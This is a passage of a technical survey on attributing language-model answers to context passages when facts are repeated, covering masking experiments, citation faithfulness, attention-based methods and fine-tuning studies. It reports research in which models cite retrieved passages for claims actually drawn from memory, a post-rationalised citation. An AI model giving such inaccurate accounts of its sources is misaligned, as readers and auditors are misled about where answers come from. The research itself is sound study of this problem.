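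*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers in explainable AI have adopted the degree of responsibility as an attribution score. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use it to investigate accidents caused by teams of AI agents and robots. If two commands were each sufficient for an accident, each gets a score of one half. Du and Chen show that, for a broad class of incidents, their method agrees with a test from the law of negligence. Something passes this test if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Note A passes as part of the set A and C, and note B as part of B and C.

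Du and Chen warn that these degrees are not shares and need not add up to 1; in the running example they add up to 2. The degrees also don't reflect the size of an effect, so a passage that barely changed the dose would get the same degree as one that halved it. A passage's degree also falls as the number of copies grows. With ten allergy notes, each gets 1/10, while C keeps its 1.

But a low degree is easier to interpret than a diluted Shapley value. A degree of 1/10 means ten notes must be removed before the answer changes. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree to measure how well a system tolerates faults, since a system whose parts each have a degree of 1/3 can lose any two of them. Copies are a weaker safeguard because they protect against a lost page but not against a mistake in the original.

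### When one copy acts first

When two causes are each sufficient for an effect, sometimes only one of them produces it. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Philosophers call this pre-emption. If the language model got the allergy from A and would have used B only if A were absent, then A is like Suzy's throw and B is like Billy's.

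The degree of responsibility depends on whether the analyst's causal model includes this difference. If it includes only who threw, Suzy and Billy each get one half. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy gets zero. Suzy then gets one, or one half if the analyst rules out the unrealistic case where Billy's perfectly aimed throw misses. Which source a language model read corresponds to whose rock hit, and removal tests do not reveal it.

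Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, proposes that in such cases an analyst should treat a possible cause as pre-empted only if independent evidence supports that. Du and Chen can often obtain this evidence because the agents in their system sign every message and cite the earlier messages they act on. Before calculating, they exclude commands whose effects never reached the accident. There is no comparable record when a language model reads two notes, so assigning one half to each note is a sensible default.

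An auditor could also reach one half if they are sure that the model read only one note but consider A and B equally likely. The note it read has a degree of 1 and the other has 0, so the expected degree is one half for each. Chockler and Halpern use an expected value of this kind to define blame, based on what someone knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10. An auditor who reports one half for both notes should explain whether both played a part or the auditor doesn't know which one did.

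### How often answers rest on repeated facts

Yuan and colleagues annotated 420 questions from two benchmarks of long documents containing text, tables and charts. For MMLongBench-Doc, whose questions are about whole PDFs, they searched each document for other places where the required facts appeared. For MMDocRAG, they examined the 15 candidate quotations supplied with each question.

| Questions | Share with a strict copy outside the listed evidence |
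|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc, main sample | 19.5% |
| MMLongBench-Doc, earlier sample used to develop the rules | 42.6% |
| MMDocRAG | 28.1% |

The two MMLongBench-Doc samples differ by more than chance would explain, and Yuan and colleagues treat the lower figure as their estimate. Across both samples, copies affected 54% of the questions about financial reports (14 of 26) but 4% of those about tutorial slides. In the main sample, about half of the questions with copies had a copy in a different medium.

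Claude, a language model, labelled the questions, and two people independently checked 30 from each benchmark, half of them labelled as having copies. Of the 30 questions labelled as having copies across both benchmarks, they confirmed strict copies in 28 and considered the other two loose. Both reviewers also found copies in 4 of the 30 questions labelled copy-free. Correcting for these errors would raise the rates to roughly 30–33% for MMLongBench-Doc and 34–36% for MMDocRAG, but the correction is imprecise because it relies on only 15 questions labelled copy-free per benchmark.

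Ignoring copies distorts comparisons between systems as well as explanations of single answers. On 46 questions where the fact needed for the answer also appeared on another page, accepting any page that stated the fact raised the measured success of four retrieval programs by 13 to 24 percentage points. On MMDocRAG, giving credit for equivalent quotations reversed 11% of the pairwise rankings among 65 of the stronger systems.

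### Masking one place or all of them

The main masking experiment used 154 facts: 56 that had a copy on another page, and 98 controls whose key number or phrase appeared only in the listed evidence. Each model received six pages, including the evidence and any copy. Yuan and colleagues covered the relevant lines with gray boxes or, for the text-only model, replaced them with a placeholder. They first masked only the listed evidence, then every place where they had found the fact stated.

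The table covers the facts with copies that each model answered correctly before any masking.

| Model | Correct without a mask | Still correct, listed evidence masked | Still correct, every known copy masked | Failed only when every copy was masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 25 | 9 | 16 (55%) |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 20 | 8 | 12 (46%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 30 | 17 | 13 (41%) |
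| Qwen3-4B, text only | 25 | 19 | 5 | 14 (56%) |

The answers in the last column depended on the fact but not on the listed evidence alone. Masking random lines of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers, so losing visible text does not explain the result. The samples are small, and the 95% interval for GPT-6.1 Sol is 23% to 59%.

Yuan and colleagues had decided in advance to count the masking as validated for a model only if at most 20% of the controls the model couldn't answer without the document survived it. Qwen2.5-VL and the text model met this standard, at 14% and 12%. The masking was not validated for the other two models, as InternVL3 narrowly missed the standard at 20.4% and GPT-6.1 Sol missed it clearly at 28.4%. For most of the controls that survived, the fact was still somewhere on the pages, for instance in a picture that the masks did not cover. This leftover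 evidence helps an answer survive both masks, so it probably makes the percentages in the last column too low.

Repeated facts can also cause safeguards built on masking to withhold correct answers. A method called EVICT masks the region that a model cites and withholds the answer if the answer stays the same. If Qwen2.5-VL always cited the listed evidence, this test would withhold 86% of its correct answers when the fact had a copy, compared with 16% for the controls. Only 18% of the 99 usable boxes that the model actually cited overlapped any statement of the fact, so these figures do not describe EVICT in actual use.

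Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite with the text model, using 128 altered contexts. When a fact had a copy, the listed evidence scored about a third as high as in the controls, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. The combined score of all the places that stated the fact was about the same as the score of the single place in a control. This fits the earlier calculation, in which two copies split the credit without losing any of it. But the rankings changed considerably between 64 and 128 altered contexts, so the averages are more reliable than the scores for any one question.

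### Finding the copies automatically

An auditor rarely has a list of copies. Yuan and colleagues built a detector that assembles one with Qwen2.5-VL, without further training:

1. Show the model the region under test, along with the question and answer, and have it write down the fact and its key numbers or phrases.
2. Search the document for blocks of text that contain those key strings or closely match the fact.
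3. Show the model each candidate block and ask whether that block alone establishes the same fact with the same value.
4. Mask the original region and every block that passes.

The next table compares this with simpler methods on the three models other than GPT-6.1 Sol. Its third column gives the share of additional masked blocks that were copies.

| What the researchers masked | Answers that survived | Additional blocks that were copies | Relative area masked |
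|---|---|---|---|
| Listed evidence only | 76–86% | none added | not reported |
| Evidence and detected copies | 32–38% | 61% | 1 |
| Evidence and every block with a key string | 8–21% | 27% | 3.1 |
| Every annotated copy | 20–24% | reference | not reported |

The detector closed 78% of the gap between masking the listed evidence and masking every annotated copy. For Qwen2.5-VL, survival was 86.2% after masking the listed evidence, 37.9% after masking with the detector, and 24.1% after masking every annotated copy. Masking every block that contained a key string lowered survival further than the detector did, but it removed much more unrelated text and changed whether the model was right on 9.5% of the controls, compared with 3.3% for the detector.

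The detector did less well as a search tool. It found 47% of the pages with copies, and half of the pages it flagged were in the annotations. A reviewer then found that ten of the apparent false alarms were real copies that the annotator had missed. Counting these raised the share of pages found to 55%, still below the 70% target, and the share of flagged pages that were correct to 68%. The detector could still close most of the masking gap because the six-page inputs contained only some of each document's copies. It found a copy for 21 of the 29 facts in the Qwen2.5-VL test.

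For an audit, missing a copy is a serious error because it can reduce a fact's score to zero. If the context contains three allergy notes and the detector finds only two, the third remains after those two are removed, and the log-probability does not fall. A detector that finds each copy independently with a probability of 0.55 will find all three only 17% of the time. A small fall in log-probability may therefore mean only that the detector missed a copy. A large fall is easier to interpret, provided that the masked blocks contained little else.

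### Deciding what counts as the same fact

The reverse error is to include too many passages in the set. If an analyst mistakenly adds passage C to the allergy notes, the allergy's score becomes 10 instead of 6. Identifying copies by matching numbers makes this error likely, because a figure such as 41% can recur in a report with unrelated meanings. Only a quarter of the pages that contained a key string were annotated as copies.

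Loose copies are harder to classify. Including them would raise the share of affected questions from 19.5% to 22.7% in MMLongBench-Doc and from 28.1% to 41.8% in MMDocRAG. If only the strict copies are masked, the remaining text may still be enough for an approximately correct answer. Masking the loose copies as well tests whether the answer depends on a vaguer fact. Which copies to mask depends on the claim being audited, so an auditor should write down the fact before searching for copies of it.

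A model can also get this judgement wrong. Cho and Lee, who divide documents into atomic facts, combine separate rankings for each quality criterion to make their language model's judgements more stable. Yuan and colleagues tested two open models on whether a quotation by itself stated a given fact. The first found 58% of the true matches, but 22% of the matches it reported were wrong. The second found 87%, but 35% of its reported matches were wrong. Of the 49 annotated copies that were in a different medium from the original, the first model missed 24 and the second missed 13.

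Even a complete and correct set of copies does not show which source the model read. With the text model, 19 of 25 answers survived when the researchers masked only the listed evidence, and the same number did when they masked only the copies, so either was usually enough to support the answer. Enlarging the set to the whole context helps little. In *Cited but Unused*, the resulting fall in log-probability separated claims taken from the passages from claims taken from memory with an AUROC of only 0.619 to 0.751.

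## Citations and internal traces as evidence of the source used

Either allergy note in the running example supports the recommendation, so a doctor checking it doesn't need to know which one the model read. A list that shows both gives her a second place to look if one is missing or unclear. On this view, an attribution should name every supporting passage, and a method that gives both notes a score of zero hides the text she needs.

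An auditor who suspects that one of the notes came from an unreliable upload needs to know which copy the model used. Removing text cannot show this, so some researchers examine the model's internal computation instead. Citations seem to offer an easier way to find out, because a "[1]" after a claim appears to show where the claim came from.

### Correct and faithful citations

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if, in addition, the document was in the model's context and helped cause the statement.

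Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany, and it answers "Berlin" and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from that document. If the model drew the answer from its training and then found a document to support it, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The answer and citation read the same in both cases. A model that matches on words alone might also cite a document that mentions only Berlin's nightlife, and that citation would be both incorrect and unfaithful.

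Some systems are designed to write the answer first and then search for documents that match it, so their citations cannot reflect how the answer arose. A model that writes its citations along with the answer may cite the sources it used, but nothing guarantees that it will.

Correct citations are enough for a reader to check an answer, provided that they cover the right claims. Wallat and colleagues describe a model's answer to a question about how long a character in a novel was in a coma. The model cited several documents for the book's title, which was already in the question, and none for its answer of three months. The answer would still have scored well on an average over all its citations.

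Duplicate documents make it harder to define a faithful citation. If two documents name Berlin as the capital, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so by the but-for test neither caused it and no citation could be faithful. Wallat and colleagues avoid this result by using a weaker condition, that altering the relevant information in the cited document should change either the statement or the process that produced it. The process may change because the model switches to other evidence. A citation can therefore be faithful even if the answer stays the same, but only internal evidence could confirm that the model switched.

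Their experiment tests another condition, that adding an irrelevant document should not change the citations. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They took short phrases that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", appended each to another document, and asked the question again. In 63% to 70% of cases, the new answer contained the same phrase. Among those answers, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

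The two higher figures come from bait, so they do not estimate how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. A relevant document with the answer pasted at the end may also come close to supporting the claim. But a few repeated words were often enough to attract a citation, which is a reason for caution when contexts are repetitive.

### Changing a value to find where a claim came from

*Cited but Unused* replaces a fact in every passage to test whether a claim came from the context or from model memory:

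1. Find a number, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages but not in the question.
2. Replace it with a false value throughout the passages, including their titles.
3. Ask the question again.
4. Count the claim as drawn from the context if the model gives the false value, and as drawn from memory if it gives the original.

In one case, the edited passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but the model still wrote 1977 and cited three passages for that date. In another, the model followed the edited passages and dated the first iPhone to 1967, so its citation was faithful even though the answer was wrong.

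The false value replaces every copy at once, so the model can't recover the original from another passage. Like masking every copy, the test therefore measures the answer's dependence on the fact but doesn't show which copy the model used.

The main test gave each model 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers, with five retrieved passages per question.

| Model | Claims drawn from memory | Share of those claims with a citation |
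|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 17% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 44% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 95% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 89% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 94% |

The four larger models cited sources for claims from memory about as often as for claims from the passages, so a citation is almost no evidence of a claim's origin. The rate also rose with model size within the Qwen family, although the differences among its three largest models are uncertain.

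These percentages depend on how implausible the false value is. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model relied on memory for 4.6% of claims when dates were moved by 2 to 5 years, and for 16.3% when they were moved by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date may be reasonable, and the model might have used the unaltered passage, so the result for the smaller change is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

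In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model gave the false value but also stated the true one and said the source looked wrong. *Cited but Unused* counts these claims as drawn from the context, and excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Three annotators who judged 120 of this model's answers tended to attribute such cases to memory. Their majority verdict matched the automatic labels 82.8% of the time.

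An earlier version of the experiment produced much higher rates because it left some copies of the original value in the input. It edited the body of each passage but not the title. If the title was "2016 Summer Olympics" and the edited text said 2029, a model could read 2016 from the title, and the test would wrongly count the answer as coming from memory. Editing the titles and discarding cases where the value also appeared in the question greatly lowered the rates.

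| Questions and model | Rate before the correction | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA, Qwen2.5 1.5 billion | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| ASQA, Qwen2.5 7 billion | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| ASQA, Llama-3.1 8 billion | 22.3% | 15.7% |
| ELI5 (long explanations), Qwen2.5 7 billion | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| QAMPARI (lists of answers), Qwen2.5 7 billion | 16.2% | 2.4% |

The last two corrected rates are based on only four and three claims from memory, respectively. People found the error only because they checked the labels by hand. An auditor who searches the passages for copies could easily overlook a title or a file name in the same way.

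### Ten ways to detect a claim from memory

Replacing values requires generating a new answer for every claim, so *Cited but Unused* also tested whether ten scores that take less computation could detect which claims came from memory. It compared them by AUROC, which here is the probability that a score ranks a claim from memory above one from the context.

Suppose a method scores two claims from memory at 0.9 and 0.4, and three claims from the context at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each claim from memory with each claim from the context makes six pairs. The claim from memory has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

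| What the method measures | AUROC across six models | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the next-token distributions with and without the context, at the disputed value | 0.671–0.900 | 0.789 |
| Change in the model's uncertainty at the disputed value when the context is removed | 0.697–0.877 | 0.788 |
| Effect of the whole context on the sentence (ConSens) | 0.619–0.751 | 0.699 |
| Whether passages are sufficient for the claim | 0.596–0.807 | 0.674 |
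| Change in the sentence's log-probability when the context is removed | 0.596–0.725 | 0.669 |
| Leave-one-out, summed over passages | 0.552–0.679 | 0.615 |
| Leave-one-out, highest-scoring passage | 0.541–0.667 | 0.613 |
| Whether passages are necessary for the claim | 0.521–0.692 | 0.594 |
| Whether a passage entails the claim | 0.452–0.553 | 0.514 |
| Likelihood margin between memory and evidence (TrustMargin) | 0.380–0.525 | 0.462 |

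Most of the highest values are unreliable because they come from the smallest model, which had only six claims from memory. The researchers ran ContextCite on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with 64 altered contexts, and it reached 0.507. None of these methods was designed for this purpose, and a passage can contribute to an answer that the model could also produce from memory.

Entailment software, which judges whether a passage implies a claim, did no better than chance. *Cited but Unused* argues that this is inevitable, because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That argument fits ordinary contexts but not this experiment, where the editing left no passage that agreed. None of the 35 claims from memory had its value in the cited passage, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims from the context. A reliable check should have rejected almost all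 of the 35, but their average entailment score was higher than that of the claims from the context (0.329 against 0.214), so the software apparently did not detect the changed numbers. Better software might do well on edited passages, but in an unedited context both kinds of claim can have a supporting passage, and a check of support alone could not then tell them apart.

The best-performing scores compare the model's predictions at the disputed value with and without the context. An auditor would not know in advance which value to check. When the researchers scanned every number in an answer instead, the AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

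These scores also measure what the model knows, which can differ from what it used. Of 220 claims that this model could make without any context, it drew only 13.2% from memory in the test, compared with 2.9% of the 205 it could not make. Prior knowledge therefore raises the chance that a claim came from memory, but usually isn't enough to show that it did.

Even a fairly good ranking can produce mostly false alarms when the target is rare. If failing to flag a claim made from memory is c times as bad as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile only when the share of correct flags exceeds 1/(1 + c). If the two errors are equally bad, more than half the flags must be correct, and the best model reached 45%. If a miss is five times as bad, more than one flag in six must be correct. A five-to-one ratio might be reasonable in a medical audit, since a false alarm only makes someone reread a passage.

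### What attention can reveal

*Cited but Unused* found almost no useful signal in the model's output probabilities while the context was present, but it did not test methods that read the model's internal state. Those methods rely on the structure of transformers, the networks behind most current language models. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's information separately.

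For each earlier token, an attention head computes an attention weight, which determines how strongly the head reads that token, and a value vector, which carries the information it reads. Attention-based attribution adds up the attention weights for each context unit, which takes little extra compute because the model already computes them.

Averaging over all heads gives unreliable results because heads do different jobs. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, show a model answering a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head concentrated on the three distances that appeared in the answer, while two others attended to apparently unrelated text. Their method, AT2, therefore gives each head h its own coefficient θ_h:

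score of a unit = Σ_h θ_h × (attention from the answer to the unit in head h)

AT2 learns the coefficients once for each model. It removes random sets of units from training examples and adjusts the coefficients until the scores predict how the answer's probability changes. After that, it can attribute a new answer without removing anything. AT2 performed about as well as methods that test many altered contexts for every answer, and was several times faster.

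AT2 is trained to predict the effects of removing parts of the context, which is a weakness when the context contains copies. Suppose a model reads the allergy mainly from note A, and the heads' attention would justify scores of 5 for A and 1 for B. The best linear prediction of the removal effects is still 3 for each note, as with ContextCite. The scores of 5 and 1 would be counted as less accurate in training, even if they correctly described which note the model read. Unequal AT2 scores for two copies may still hint at which one the model read, but removal tests cannot confirm it.

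### How a model decides to cite

Activation patching tests whether an internal component matters to a particular behaviour. The researcher runs the model on two similar inputs and saves its internal activations, the numbers it computes along the way. She then repeats one run with a single activation from the other and measures how far the output moves:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

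"Clean" is the output measure on the input that produces the behaviour, and "corrupted" is the same measure on the input that doesn't. If clean is 4, corrupted is −2, and patching one component into the corrupted run raises the measure to 1, the component restores half of the difference.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, applied this to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model short factual questions with one document, which either contained the answer or was irrelevant. Their measure was how strongly the model preferred an opening bracket, which starts a citation, to a full stop.

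No single head controlled the decision. Disrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring any one head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. Much of the mechanism seemed to depend on matching names. When the document stated that Kampala was the capital of Uganda, an early layer marked "Uganda" there, and the mark carried over to the same word in the question. Changing the activation at that word in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, although the question's text was the same in both runs.

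The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences on the citation. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the process that adds the citation may run in parallel with the one that produces the answer. If so, a citation could point to one copy while the answer came from another. That the processes run in parallel remains a hypothesis, because they did not map how the model produced the answer and so could not compare the two.

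They also showed that the components they found affect whether the model cites. Strengthening them by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening a stricter set by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. On a harder task, 6,808 HotpotQA questions with several documents, the same 20% increase raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%, so the model still failed almost every time. An auditor should be cautious about this kind of repair, since adding citations does not make the model use the documents.

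### Combining removal with internal evidence

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, start with removal and then look inside the model. Their method, ARC-JSD, removes one sentence at a time and compares the model's next-token distributions before and after. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is based on the KL divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½ D_KL(p ‖ m) + ½ D_KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q)

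The result lies between 0 and 1 bit for each token, and a sentence's score is the sum over the answer's tokens. Li and colleagues tested four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on TyDi QA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. ARC-JSD's highest-scoring sentence matched the annotated evidence more often than those of earlier methods, an average improvement of about 10.7%. It also ran up to three times faster. However, the annotations mark the sentence that supports the answer, which may not be the one the model used.

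Li and colleagues suggest reporting that the model used no evidence passage when every score is below 0.02 bits. This report can be wrong when passages repeat one another. If the context contains only the two allergy notes, removing either one barely changes the output, so the system would report that the model ignored the record.

The researchers identified the components involved by removing the highest-scoring sentence and measuring how much each head's and MLP's contribution to the next-token distribution changed. The most affected heads were mostly in the higher layers. The researchers then reduced the influence of the five most relevant components when these appeared to push the answer in the wrong direction. On 200 HotpotQA questions, the rate at which the model contradicted a correct answer in its context fell from 13.4% to 8.2%, while its factual score barely changed, from 76.1 to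 75.9. Reducing the influence of random components instead lowered the contradiction rate only to 12.7% and the factual score to 69.4.

This is good evidence that the chosen components affect how the model uses its context. It does not help identify which copy the model read, because the comparison still relies on deleting a sentence. If an identical sentence remains, the components may receive the same information from it and show little change.

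### Has anyone identified which copy a model read?

No published study appears to have put identical copies of a fact in a full language model's context and identified which copy the model used. The closest evidence comes from *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann et al., 2025), which trained a much smaller model, a four-layer transformer, on lists of up to 200 algebraic facts such as "kc = f". The letters changed meaning from one list to the next, so the model had to work out each answer from the list itself.

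The model relied mainly on one attention head to copy the answer when the fact it needed appeared earlier in the list. In activation patching, this head raised the correct answer's probability by 0.91 on average, and no other head raised it by more than 0.08. More than 97% of the time, the head promoted the token it attended to, even if that token was wrong.

One of their examples contains both "kc = f" and the reversed fact "ck = f". Asked for "kc", the head attended to the exact match and ignored the reversed fact. Without the exact match, it attended to the reversed fact and still promoted "f". The attention pattern revealed this pre-emption, which removing either fact alone would not have done.

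When Todd and colleagues instead gave the model "kc = f" and a false "kc = j", the head attended to both facts and promoted both answers. A model may therefore read several copies at once, leaving no single source to find. However, this model was trained for one task, and the two copies of "kc" had different answers, so a full language model reading two identical hospital notes might behave differently.

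Attention can also mislead, because text may direct the model to a fact without containing it. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) distinguishes between words from which the model can recover an answer and words that affect whether it attends to the relevant name. An "Allergies" heading might lead the model to note A and so influence the answer without being the source of the fact.

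A better test would change what the model reads at one copy and leave the text alone. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) did something similar for repeated names. It replaced only the value vector that a head read at a name's first mention, using the vector from a prompt with a different name in that position. If the head's output follows the new name, the head must be carrying what it read there. The same technique could be adapted to the two allergy notes:

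1. Give an open model a record with two identical notes about a penicillin allergy, and confirm that it answers correctly with either note alone.
2. Run it on a record that differs only in naming sulfa drugs, and save the value vectors at both notes.
3. Return to the first record, hold the attention weights fixed, and substitute the saved vectors at note A only. Measure how far the answer shifts towards the one for a sulfa allergy.
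4. Repeat this for note B, for both notes together, and for an unrelated passage as a control.

| Shift after replacing A | Shift after replacing B | Shift after replacing both | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | None | Large | The model read A |
| None | Large | Large | The model read B |
| Moderate | Moderate | Large | The model read both |
| None | None | Large | Either note can make up for the other, so the source is still unknown |

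If the researcher edits A in the text, the model can attend more to B. Holding the attention weights fixed prevents this, but later layers can still respond to the contradiction between A and B, so the outcome in the last row of the table remains possible.

The order of the notes also matters. A language model processes text from left to right, so its internal representation of note B can include information from note A. The model might then take the allergy from B's tokens even though that information came partly from A. The researcher would have to change the information passing directly from A to the answer separately from the information passing from A to B. The question's tokens may also carry information from the notes, so the researcher would have to change that information separately too. Giving the notes different headings and then swapping them would show whether the model tends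 to use the note in a particular position or the note from a particular source.

The test needs checking on cases with a known answer. A researcher could block the model's attention to note B, so that it can read the allergy only from note A, and see whether the test identifies A. She could then repeat the check with A blocked instead. Until a method passes such a check, an auditor has no good reason to treat an attention pattern as proof of which copy the model read.

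## When the model's memory or its own reasoning holds the same information

An auditor can, in principle, find and remove every mention of a patient's allergy, because only the patient's records contain it. Published facts are harder to remove. Suppose the doctor's context also includes passage G, a guideline that recommends a lower dose of the chosen drug for patients with weak kidneys. If the model learned this guideline in training, deleting G from the context does not remove the guideline from the model's memory.

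Removing G might lower the answer's log-probability by 3 in a model that had never been trained on the guideline, but by only 0.1 in one that had learned it. A passage about hospital parking might also score 0.1. A low score can therefore mean that a passage is irrelevant or that the model has already learned the information in it. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a documentation passage that correctly explains how to use a function in the pandas software library. The passage supports the model's answer but gets a low score because the model has already learned how to use the function.

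### Planting knowledge by fine-tuning

Developers rarely publish their training data, so an outsider usually can't tell what a model has learned. Trinh and colleagues got around this by teaching the models themselves:

1. Fine-tune a model, which means training it further, on a collection of cybersecurity texts. Keep the original as the base model.
2. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, choose three relevant passages from that collection and three from another collection that was not part of the fine-tuning.
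3. Shuffle the six passages and have GPT-4o join them into one document, with a marker showing where each passage begins.
4. Score the passages in both the base model and the fine-tuned one, and compare the results.

They used Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B. The attribution methods were ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and keeps the parts that most affect the answer. TokenShapley compares the model's internal representations of the answer with those of the context.

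When the models answered without any context, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama and from 53.8% to 96.8% for the smaller Qwen model. They may not have learned the answers from the passages, because one definition in the paper includes the questions and answers in the fine-tuning data. The models could also have seen the other collection during their original training.

### How the rankings changed

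Rank agreement compares a method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning. If A₁ is the share of the top one that both rankings have in common, A₂ the share of the top two, and so on, then

rank agreement = ½A₁ + ¼A₂ + ⅛A₃ + …

Identical rankings score 1. Because the top place counts for half the total, swapping only the first two passages lowers the score to about 0.5. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.32 on average.

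Two other measures use the base model's accuracy. The recovered share is how much of the accuracy gained from the full context remains when the model sees only the highest-scoring passages. The lost share is how much of that gain disappears when the model sees everything except those passages. The last two columns of the table give both shares for Qwen3 32B, using the top three passages.

| Method | Rank agreement, Llama 3 8B | Rank agreement, Qwen3 8B | Rank agreement, Qwen3 32B | Recovered share | Lost share |
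|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

Rank agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, and the lowest values are barely better than chance. Some of this change may be unrelated to the planted knowledge, since any further training could alter the rankings. A control model fine-tuned on unrelated text would help separate the two effects, but Trinh and colleagues do not report one. They found that ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all use the answer's log-probability, tended to give lower scores after fine-tuning, as one would expect if memory had made the passages less necessary. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly.

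The last two columns show the effect of repetition within the context. TracLLM's top three passages alone recovered the whole gain, but removing them lost only 44% of it, because the other three passages contained much of the same information.

### Separating memory from context

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether they could use the scores to identify which passages came from the fine-tuning collection. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, they labelled a passage "context" if it received at least an equal share of the credit, and "memory" otherwise. For ContextCite and TracLLM, they compared each passage's score with how well the model could produce the answer without any context. Half the passages belonged to each group, so guessing would be right half the time. The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley with Llama.

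This failure was predictable because the test included only questions that the fine-tuned model, but not the base model, answered correctly without context. The fine-tuned model could therefore answer without any of the six passages, including the three that were new to it, so removing a new passage might have as little effect as removing a familiar one. The labels also record which collection each passage came from, which may differ from where the model got its answer.

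Methods that use a model's internal state have done better at a related task. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, built examples in which a model had only one source for a name. They deleted the name from the passage if the model could recall it unaided, and left it in otherwise. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two cases from the model's internal activations. The probe reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of up to 0.96 out of 1. Classifiers given only the text reached about 0.65 to 0.68, so wording alone does not explain the probe's result.

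However, an auditor is most likely to need such a probe when both sources are available. In that situation, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. Brink and colleagues conclude that models usually prefer the context, but they had no independent record of which source the model used in those cases. The probe also made more mistakes when an unrelated passage happened to contain the correct answer, and its score fell to 0.724.

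### Tests that resemble the methods they evaluate

Researchers often evaluate an attribution method by removing the units it scores highest and measuring how far the answer's log-probability falls. This is circular for leave-one-out, which uses the same fall to score each unit. If the test removes one unit, no method can beat exact leave-one-out on the same units. ContextCite has a similar advantage on the linear datamodeling score, which measures how well a method predicts the effects of altering the context, because ContextCite fits its weights to predict those effects.

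Trinh and colleagues compared these tests with their own combined score, which is the harmonic mean of rank agreement and the geometric mean of the recovered and lost shares. The table gives results for Qwen3 8B. The removal tests use HotpotQA, while the combined score uses the cybersecurity questions and the top three passages.

| Method | Fall in log-probability, top unit removed | Linear datamodeling score | Combined score |
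|---|---|---|---|
| AttriBoT | 92.24 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| TracLLM | 88.65 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| ContextCite | 45.20 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| TokenShapley | 3.47 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

TokenShapley comes last in both removal tests but first on the combined score. The different questions might explain part of this reversal. TokenShapley may also be poor at finding the sentences that matter in HotpotQA, and a circular test can still detect a poor method. The removal tests also do not always favour the expected winner. With Llama on HotpotQA, removing ContextCite's top unit caused a fall of 41.66, compared with 23.29 for AttriBoT. Exact leave-one-out could not have done worse than ContextCite on the same units, so AttriBoT's approximations or a difference in the units must be responsible.

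The circularity is most harmful when information is repeated. In the running example with both allergy notes, leave-one-out ranks passage C first and would score 4 on this test, while a method that ranked note A first would score 0. The method that missed the allergy would therefore score higher. Removing two units would reverse the result if the second method ranked A and B highest, since deleting both notes lowers the log-probability by 6. But deleting context cannot show that the model also has the guideline in memory.

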